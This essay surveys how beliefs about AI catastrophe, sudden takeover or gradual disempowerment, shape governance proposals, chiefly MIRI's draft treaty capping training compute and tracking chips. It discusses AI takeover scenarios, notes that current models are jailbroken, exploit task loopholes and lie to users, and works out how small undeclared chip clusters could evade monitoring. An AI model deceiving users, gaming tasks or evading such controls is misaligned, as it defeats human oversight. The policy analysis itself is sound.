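# How beliefs about AI catastrophe shape AI governance proposals

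## How a catastrophe scenario leads to a policy proposal

AI governance means shaping the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with catastrophes in which AI would kill a large share of humanity or permanently take away people's control over their future. No such catastrophe has happened, so anyone who proposes rules against one starts from an expectation of how it would happen. This expectation, called a threat model, describes who or what would act, by what steps, how fast, and with what warning.

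People with different threat models ask governments for different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants an international treaty that halts the development of more capable systems. Others want laws that keep people in certain jobs and offices, or want hospitals, banks and power companies to prepare for failures. The phrase "AI legislation" covers all these proposals and many others. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They complain that the press has used the label of landmark AI legislation for both a Colorado act against biased automated decisions and a California act on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

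Two kinds of catastrophe recur in these debates. In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems seize control faster than people can respond. Most versions involve superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. In gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues have described, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI takes over their roles.

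Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. In domination, people fall under the systems' illegitimate power. In incapacitation, they lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humans as a species lose their influence over where civilization goes. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a person might eat well, have friends and do satisfying work in a society whose direction no human affects any longer.

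### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two causal routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. Her main example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without an off switch, so the system acquires computing power, uses it to find better ways of acquiring more, and gets rid of the people who might interfere.

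Kasirzadeh takes this story apart with systems analysis, the study of how disturbances travel between the connected parts of a whole. She finds that it rests on three assumptions:

- A single machine is the source of the disturbance.
- The world's infrastructure is so connected that this machine can quickly reach all the parts that matter, from factories to energy grids.
- Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing pushes back in the way that scarce prey limits the number of predators.

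Someone who thinks that rival AI systems would resist, or that important networks would remain inaccessible, has reason to doubt the whole hypothesis.

According to the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited damage to a different cluster of institutions over a long time, and none could end civilization alone. The damages interact and gradually weaken society's ability to repair itself, until a triggering event causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, deepfakes have made rational public argument nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any official source riot, governments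 busy at home fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story makes such a collapse imaginable, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate the probability, though she sees no inherent reason to think an accumulative collapse less plausible than the decisive kind. Some object that earlier civilizations fell without taking humanity with them. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis can spread, but the economies and supply chains it disrupted did not collapse for good. The weakest part of the hypothesis is its explanation of why an accumulative collapse would be beyond recovery.

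Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, illustrates the distinction with two cases from outside AI. Nuclear war is a decisive risk, because a few people have central control of the weapons and could start it on purpose. A financial crisis is an accumulative risk, which she also calls "aggregative". Banks slowly lose their capacity to absorb losses, nobody notices or corrects this, and then a shock sets off a crisis that no single powerful bank engineered.

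She concludes that if AI progress stopped because the science proved too hard, the danger from a superintelligence would go away, but the accumulative danger would remain, since it comes from the spread of AI through governments, markets and armies without suitable safeguards. A legal cap on capabilities would presumably also fail to remove the accumulative danger.

Kasirzadeh recommends a different kind of governance for each route to catastrophe. She proposes central control to address decisive risk, through international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict development protocols, and a coordinated emergency response. This approach is modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain a dangerous technology. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks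 to the whole financial system. She wants governments to do both. The network depends on someone being able to tell when accumulated damage is nearing a critical threshold, and she leaves setting those thresholds to later work.

Accumulative risk overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in a collapse. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require one and could be completed in a country that stays orderly and prosperous.

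### Four questions between a scenario and a proposal

Kasirzadeh moves from scenario to policy in a few sentences. Taken slowly, the step involves four questions:

1. Where does the point of no return lie?
2. Does a warning come before it?
3. Whose conduct would have to change?
4. How much cost does the danger justify?

The point of no return is the last moment at which people could still prevent the catastrophe. In the paperclip maximizer scenario, it may come when the developer switches the system on, before anyone outside the company has noticed a problem. In the 2040 story, it comes some time before the blackout, because a more resilient society would have survived the same attack, but no one in the story could have known exactly when. A measure that takes effect after this point cannot prevent the catastrophe.

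In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence against a catastrophe: preventing it from starting, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to survive it if it does. People who believe catastrophe becomes unavoidable once a machine is switched on can rely only on prevention. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly find that, for AI harms in general, prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, and possibly essential when it happens too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they risk forbidding too much.

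A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but limited enough to recover from. People who expect one can wait for it, provided that somebody will recognize it. Vredenburgh gives a reason to doubt this in the accumulative case. Before the financial crisis, deregulation let banks hold less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its trouble never led to stricter rules. The system looked robust until it reached the tipping point. In such a case, there is no warning unless someone looks for it. Since the crisis, central banks have turned to stress tests, which estimate what a sudden shock would do to a bank's holdings, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop comparable tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

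The two hypotheses require very different groups to change their conduct. If the danger is one superintelligent system, those groups are the few organizations able to build it, the firms that supply their chips, and the states with authority over both. If the danger is the spread of ordinary systems, they include every employer, ministry, bank and online platform that installs them. Curl and Rozenshtein trace the AI industry from chip designers through model developers to end users, and observe that measures become blunter closer to the chip end. A rule about chips can be applied without judging what anyone will do with them, so it suits a capability that is dangerous in any hands but works poorly against a harm that depends on how a particular welfare office uses a particular program.

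The hardest question is whether a measure is worth its cost. In the simplest calculation, it is if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the cost. When the catastrophe would kill everyone, even a tiny reduction in its probability can justify an enormous cost, so people argue instead about whether the measure reduces the probability at all.

Some philosophers and regulators prefer the precautionary principle, which says roughly that a decision-maker should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, shows that what the principle rules out depends on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose, for illustration, that each release of a new AI model carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilization. An official who considers one release sees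 a negligible risk and a large benefit, and approves it. Over a thousand releases, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, and an official who considered them all together would reject them. The principle does not specify whether to assess releases individually or together. Given the record on climate change, Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider decisions one at a time.

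Views on cost also affect whether people favor preemptive or preparatory governance. Preemptive governance restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the feared harm. Preparatory governance leaves the activity alone and builds up the information, staff and legal powers needed to act later. It costs less, but it makes sense only for someone who has already concluded that there will be time to do so.

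### An example: the duty to report incidents

A law could require AI developers to tell a public agency within days about every serious incident, such as a death, a large financial loss, or a system escaping its operators' control. California and New York have enacted broadly similar requirements. Curl and Rozenshtein classify incident reporting as a response to harm, and say it helps companies and regulators identify and deal with harms sooner. How much it helps depends almost entirely on the threat model.

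If an AI takeover is sudden, with no earlier failed or partial attempts, the takeover is the first event serious enough to report, and by the time the report arrives, the agency can do nothing about it. A duty to report incidents therefore helps only if such attempts come first and the law defines "incident" broadly enough to include them.

Now take a slow loss of human influence. A tax office, a newspaper and a bank each replace most of their staff with AI systems, and every system does what the seller promised. Nobody has anything to report. Yet a thousand such decisions, added together, may be exactly what a person who fears gradual disempowerment is afraid of. (Kasirzadeh's 2040 story falls somewhere in between. Hacked devices and attacks on power grids would fill the agency's files, but the files would help only if someone combined them across sectors and followed their joint effect,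 and she says that the methods for this still need developing.)

A duty to report incidents does the most good where harms are frequent and people recover from them. If a diagnostic program misreads one kind of scan, a report from the first hospital to notice can protect patients at other hospitals, and the regulator learns which rules to write. People who expect AI to behave like earlier technologies expect mostly harms of this sort, so they see incident reporting as a central part of good policy.

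### What the scenario leaves undecided

Two people can agree on everything that happens in a scenario and still want different laws, partly because they may disagree about what is bad about it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as failures to survive. They do not count a future in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of personal freedom. Vredenburgh would add a future in which many people survive but live very badly. Bales says that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control.

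Whether a policy is feasible matters as much. Cappelen and his co-authors describe several "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. One is a worldwide ban on research into more powerful AI. They see three obstacles to it: people would have to agree that the danger is real, individual developers have strong incentives to continue, and no developer can stop alone because they are in a race. They think a ban would most likely come about after an AI accident frightened governments into imposing one.

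That belief may give people who fear a takeover a reason to favour liability over licensing, even though licensing seems the natural choice for them. A licensing system requires a company to show that its product is safe before release, while a liability system lets the company release the product and makes it pay for the damage afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues point out that licensing is better at preventing accidents, including the one that might have brought about the ban these people hope for. They do not claim that every accident is worth having.

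Vredenburgh objects on moral grounds that a regulator who keeps safety rules lax in the hope of a useful disaster treats the disaster's victims as a mere means to other people's safety. A regulator without that intention is relying on luck, since the accident must be bad enough to provoke a ban but mild enough to survive. So people who fear the same AI catastrophe can favor either licensing or liability, depending on how they expect governments to act and what they think governments are morally permitted to do.

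People's views of these proposals also depend on how much they trust the state. Curl and Rozenshtein note that keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands often requires centralized power, and that the AI policy community is divided over whether centralizing or decentralizing the industry makes it safer. Some citizens will see a government agency that decides who may train a powerful model as protection, while others will see it as a means to a different catastrophe that Bales mentions, in which a group of people uses AI to seize power over everyone else. Partly because of such side effects, Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to strengthen defences where they can and to restrict capabilities where no defence exists.

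### Stated and implied premises

People who propose AI governance measures often say what they expect to happen. They may write in a preamble that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, or list the harms they have in mind in a bill's findings. If they give an expectation as their own reason for a proposal, it is a stated premise, and a quotation is enough to establish it as one.

An implied premise is an unstated expectation that a proposal needs in order to make sense. These premises are worth looking for because, according to the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, different approaches to governance stem from different views of "strategic parameters." The term refers to features of the world, such as the path of AI development and the prospects for regulation, that determine which interventions are appropriate. Attributing an implied premise requires evidence from the wording,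 because readers can easily read into a text what they already believe about its authors.

The best evidence that a proposal rests on a particular premise is an operative provision, such as whom the rule covers, what triggers it, when it takes effect or what it forbids. The provision should be pointless if the premise is false, and no other likely purpose should explain it equally well. For example, a treaty might put every large computing centre in the world under inspection and forbid anyone to train a model above a certain size. That would be a strange response to harms from models already in use, so it is fair to say that its drafters expect the main danger to come from models nobody has built yet. A law that applies only to developers who use very large amounts of computing power for training is weaker evidence. Its drafters may think that small models are harmless, or they may simply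 have wanted to spare small companies the paperwork. Unless the text or its official explanation supports one reading, there is not enough evidence to attribute either premise to the law.

A premise inferred from a provision should also be no stronger than the provision requires. A duty to report incidents makes sense if some serious incidents are survivable and instructive, even if others are not. A legislator who fears a sudden takeover can therefore vote for it without contradiction, perhaps because no other measure could pass. Omissions are also weak evidence of belief, since drafters may leave gradual disempowerment out of a statute because they don't believe in it, lack the legal power to address it, or plan to address it in another bill. Many laws are compromises between people with different fears, so an implied premise describes only what the text needs in order to work. The text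 alone cannot show what any one supporter privately believes.

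## The case for halting AI development by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. They want states to agree that nobody may build one. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. According to its preamble, the parties are acting because they are alarmed by the prospect of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The draft is offered as an illustration by people who say they are not policymakers.

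MIRI's Technical Governance Team worked the idea out in more detail in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles, with notes on arms control precedents, and explain why they think less demanding measures would fail. Their argument requires less certainty of catastrophe than the book's, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt that might last decades.

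### The argument for a halt

Superintelligence may come soon. Several companies say they are trying to build it, and in five years the field went from systems that couldn't hold a conversation to systems that solve hard exam questions. Scher and colleagues think a few more years of such progress could take AI past human level in nearly everything. Progress could also speed up once AI systems do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for that step run from 2028 to 2033, and expect substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years of it. The argument holds even if these dates are wrong, as long as there is a serious chance that superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to control it.

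Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Training shapes a modern model's behavior by adjusting hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the resulting goals from those weights or set them by hand. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still "jailbreak" leading models by wording requests to get output the developer tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

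Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim that alignment will come too late. Their evidence shows that current training does not reliably produce the intended behavior, but it is less informative about methods nobody has invented yet. The loopholes and lies are closer than the jailbreaks to what they fear, which is a model with aims of its own, because in a jailbreak it is a user who misdirects the model.

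They argue that this danger differs from others because nobody could undo it. They think humanity would probably survive AI-enabled wars, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. But a system able to disempower people permanently might kill them, either to stop them building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and no one would be left able to correct the mistake. In its announcement of the agreement, MIRI says there is likely a point of no return in AI development and that it does not know when developers might pass it.

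Finally, it does not matter who builds the system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

The 10% figure has some support among AI researchers. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance, but with so much at stake, even a much smaller one could justify a treaty that requires large sacrifices. How much of the danger a treaty would remove depends on its terms.

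### What the draft agreement requires

Article I forbids each party to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) or to permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI". Under MIRI's threat model, a ban on the finished system alone would be useless because the first clear violation might come after the point of no return. For the same reason, the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the agreed limits without permission is trying to build ASI, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

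The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would first have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, so they use computation as a proxy.

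This is a low cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Nobody could therefore train another GPT-4 at the original scale. People could keep using existing models, because many are freely downloadable and no government could recall them, but they could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an old model further. The technical body that runs the agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A cap below the level of existing models makes sense only if the main danger lies in models that nobody has trained yet and if a wide safety margin is worth the benefits given up.

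Enforcing the cap requires knowing where the chips are. The draft measures clusters of chips against Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place them in declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

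Small clusters are the treaty's weak point. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too, but Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They accept this difficulty because a single missed project could be fatal. If societies could recover from a few such disasters, a treaty would not need to cover clusters as small as 17 chips.

The agreement also restricts research, because a cap on training computation wouldn't stop developers from improving AI by using computation better. Article VIII covers methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across hidden sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to monitor. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance,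 officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. They concede that a few people using ordinary hardware to look for an alternative to today's methods would be much harder to detect.

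An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The reasoning is that these two states lead in AI, distrust each other and could together bring in or restrain nearly everyone else. But the council has to approve every short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so as the text stands, the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The draft compensates in part: it would let both countries verify compliance independently through their intelligence agencies, and would require members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

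Enforcement starts with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail or there is no time for them, Article XII lets a member sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware of anyone with a credible superintelligence project, including a country that never signed. The member must act proportionately, limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop when the threat is gone. The council reviews the action afterwards, although the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself here too. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of one superintelligence outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who accepts that comparison may see an airstrike on a data center as a tolerable last resort, while someone who doubts that the hardware in question could produce a superintelligence may see Article XII as a reason for states to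 bomb each other over a research program. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked for building a superintelligence after leaving.

The articles set no date or test for ending the halt. In the accompanying text, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions: an alignment research field with years of demonstrated success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because changes need consensus in the council, the United States and China could each veto lifting the restrictions.

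### How fast a compute cap erodes

A halt meant to last decades has to remain effective despite algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that would take 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024.

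To keep the permitted capability constant, the treaty's technical body would have to lower the cap as fast as the computation required for that capability falls. If the required computation falls by a factor of r each year, the cap would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 100, over ln(100) / ln(r) years. This is about 4.2 years if r is 3 and about 2.6 years if r is 6.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a check based on models that matched an earlier capability with less training computation. The reductions range from 2x to 400x per year, with a median of around 10x, and the paper warns that there is little data and the method is quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability,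 the analyst fits a line over time through the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them. The median result is a 16x fall per year, while an average weighted by the analyst's judgment is 60x. The analyst expects about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until the cap must drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Origin of the rate |
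|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate |
| 6x | 2.6 years | Illustration |
| 10x | 2.0 years | Median of the check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| 16x | 1.7 years | MIRI, median |
| 20x | 1.5 years | MIRI, expectation for the following year |
| 60x | 1.1 years | MIRI, weighted average |

The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, while MIRI's figures also include gains from later stages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that better data may account for most of the progress. If better data does account for most of it, restricting algorithms but not data work would achieve little. The MIRI draft also regulates the selection and generation of training data, but an inspector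 would have trouble telling forbidden data work from routine dataset preparation.

The limit of 16 chips depends on the same arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At half utilization, sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. (With 16-bit numbers the chips run at half the speed, so both times double.) On the day the treaty takes effect, someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, but reaching the forbidden threshold would be impractical.

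If the compute needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that once required 10^24 FLOP will require 10^22 after 4.2 years. A cluster small enough to go undeclared could do that in a week. The technical body could also shrink the permitted cluster, but to keep pace, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary computers one to two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so. This is their main reason for restricting research, the part of the plan they like least.

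The table shows what would happen if research continued as before. The full agreement should slow progress even without its research ban. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. A cap on training would make such advances harder to find, though how much harder is unknown. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the 3x rate. A jump like that might come with little warning.

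Whether erosion of the cap is dangerous also depends on how much compute a dangerous system would need. Suppose a superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with the methods available when the treaty takes effect. The 10^24 FLOP cap would be 1,000 times lower, and that margin would last 6.3 years if methods became 3 times more efficient each year, or 2.3 years if they became 20 times more efficient. Nobody knows the real number, so Scher and colleagues chose a cap they expect to be well below it.

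Even a lower cap would not stop developers from getting better results from a finished model by spending more computation each time they run it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could undermine rules based on training computation. The MIRI draft lets people run existing models on monitored chips. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much by doing research. If that changes, the treaty would also have to govern what models do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder to verify.

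### Whether states would sign, and when

The most common objection is that no government would agree to any of this. In a discussion under *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, the post's author argues that drafts like MIRI's "won't go anywhere" and so won't shape the contents of a real treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they want a text ready for when that happens. MIRI lists a crisis, a near miss, a surge of public support or policymakers changing their minds as possible triggers.

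MIRI envisions states adopting the agreement in stages. In its hypothetical path, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. Next they set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. After that they negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways of verifying them. Someone who rejects the case for a halt could still support the early steps, because they commit nobody to the later ones. But the early steps would not stop a superintelligence, so the plan works only if the later steps come in time.

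Scher and colleagues note that people who are not concerned about misalignment may also support the halt, because it would reduce the risks of geopolitical instability, mass unemployment and misuse of powerful AI. Their support would help politically, but they may want to end the halt at different times. Someone worried about unemployment might end it once governments had a plan for displaced workers, while MIRI would still be waiting for a solution to alignment. The halt also leaves existing models in use, so employers could keep replacing people with them.

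Many people would prefer to pause later, when there is better evidence of danger and less to lose if the fear proves wrong. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a pause planned for the last moment may come too late. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world, governments may build secret facilities, and inspectors have to control the use of any dangerous model already trained. AI systems that can do AI research could also find more efficient algorithms that cancel out the limits on hardware. These are good reasons to set up monitoring early, but they justify an immediate ban only if AI might be close to a dangerous level. The case for an immediate ban therefore depends heavily on the claim that superintelligence may come soon.

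Others who share MIRI's premises think the draft is too weak. As long as the chips exist, a country that breaks the agreement could build a superintelligence quickly. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving other countries time to intervene. Scher and colleagues considered this option but decided to keep the chips, partly for the benefits of existing AI and partly because the stricter plan would be harder to win support for.

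### Letting AI systems do the alignment research

Some AI developers hope to make a long halt unnecessary by having AI systems solve alignment. OpenAI had a team working on this approach but has since disbanded it, and the approach is a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. If it works, the world might need only a short pause, or none.

Scher and colleagues concede that using AI to do alignment research might work for developers who were far more cautious than today's. But they argue that early human-level systems may not be clever enough to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable systems are more likely to be misaligned themselves. Developers would have to either trust the AI researcher before they had the results meant to make it trustworthy, or get useful work from a system they knew they could not trust.

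The disagreement is about whether there is a range of ability in which an AI system can do hard alignment research and people can still control it. MIRI doubts that there is and considers relying on such a range an irresponsible gamble. A reader who thinks the range is wide will object that a halt of decades gives up the best available tool for the research. The draft treaty would also prevent developers from gathering some of the evidence that could settle this, because they could not train more capable systems to find out whether they are both useful and controllable. Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that training such systems to find out is too dangerous.

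### Surveillance and the US Constitution

The agreement would give states new powers to monitor computing facilities and track researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. They also argue that continuing on the current course is worse, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence and between one and ten people might end up controlling it. If it obeyed them, they could hold more power than any government in history.

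This reply works only if the superintelligence obeys somebody, but the main argument for the halt is that it probably would not. The reply is therefore aimed mostly at people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is. People who think superintelligence is far off will not worry about either danger, and will consider only the surveillance.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American law would constrain two tools that overlap with the agreement: government approval for developing and releasing models, and secrecy rules for AI research. They expect approval rules to survive in court. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and they think a licensing procedure with proper safeguards would be lawful even where the amendment applies. The greater difficulty is administrative. Courts will not let agencies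 claim such a large power from old statutes, so Congress would have to pass a new law, and an agency's ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Scher is also the first-named author of the draft agreement, so these objections come from someone who wants the halt. The analysis fits the draft's middle band, where developers need permission, better than it fits the flat ban above 10^24 FLOP.

Secrecy rules would be harder to defend in court. An order that forbids researchers to publish is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government could use MIRI's threat model to argue that the harm is irreparable, but immediacy is harder to show. A paper that makes training three times cheaper becomes dangerous only if other people build on it, perhaps years later. Because nobody knows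 where the point of no return lies, the government could not easily show that this particular paper would take the world past it.

The precedents don't settle the matter. In the 1990s Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, challenged a rule that required an arms-export license to publish it. A federal district court agreed that the software was speech. On appeal, Mark and Scher report, the court did not extend this ruling to object code, which instructs a machine and expresses nothing to a person, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. The closest model for secret AI research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The government went to court in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb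 works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the Act's secrecy rule is constitutional.

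## Racing, deterrence and joint control of superintelligence

Many people who reject MIRI's treaty accept one of the beliefs behind it, that whoever first builds a superintelligence could dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as enough superiority in technology and other resources to take complete control of the world. He did not think the first project would necessarily get one. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete that transition before any other began it, but if the transition took decades, several projects would probably complete it at about the same time.

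People's proposals for dealing with such an advantage depend on a second belief. Those who doubt that anyone can align a superintelligence want a halt, because they think the first builder would not control the system. Those who fear a rival's victory more than a loss of control want their own country to win the race. Others expect states to detect and sabotage each other's projects, and want to rely on deterrence. People who trust governments to share control would rather have them build the system jointly.

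### The argument for winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American victory in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to work like billions of scientists, each smarter than any human scientist, who could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improve themselves quickly.

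He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He also thinks a dictator's victory could be permanent, because a robot police force could be perfectly obedient, while past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. He expects China to be a serious competitor because it builds power plants faster than the United States and could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American labs.

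Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously and thinks a comfortable lead is the best protection against it. A country two years ahead, he argues, could stop for six months at the most dangerous stage to work on safety, while a country only two months ahead would not dare. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government worried enough to sign one would also understand how much it could gain by breaking it. He wants the United States and its allies to win first, then impose safety rules on everyone else and share peaceful uses of the technology in return. He describes American policy on nuclear power as the same kind of deal.

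Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, develop AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until the remaining adversaries were better off taking the same deal. Amodei called this an "entente" strategy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later described the earlier essay as a dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks, so it offers little guidance on how much risk to accept along the way. (In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.)

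In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is flawed whatever a reader's ethical or geopolitical preferences, even for someone who cares only about American security. This claim is easiest to defend if nobody can control the winning system, because the coalition would then gain nothing from its lead.

### A two-country example

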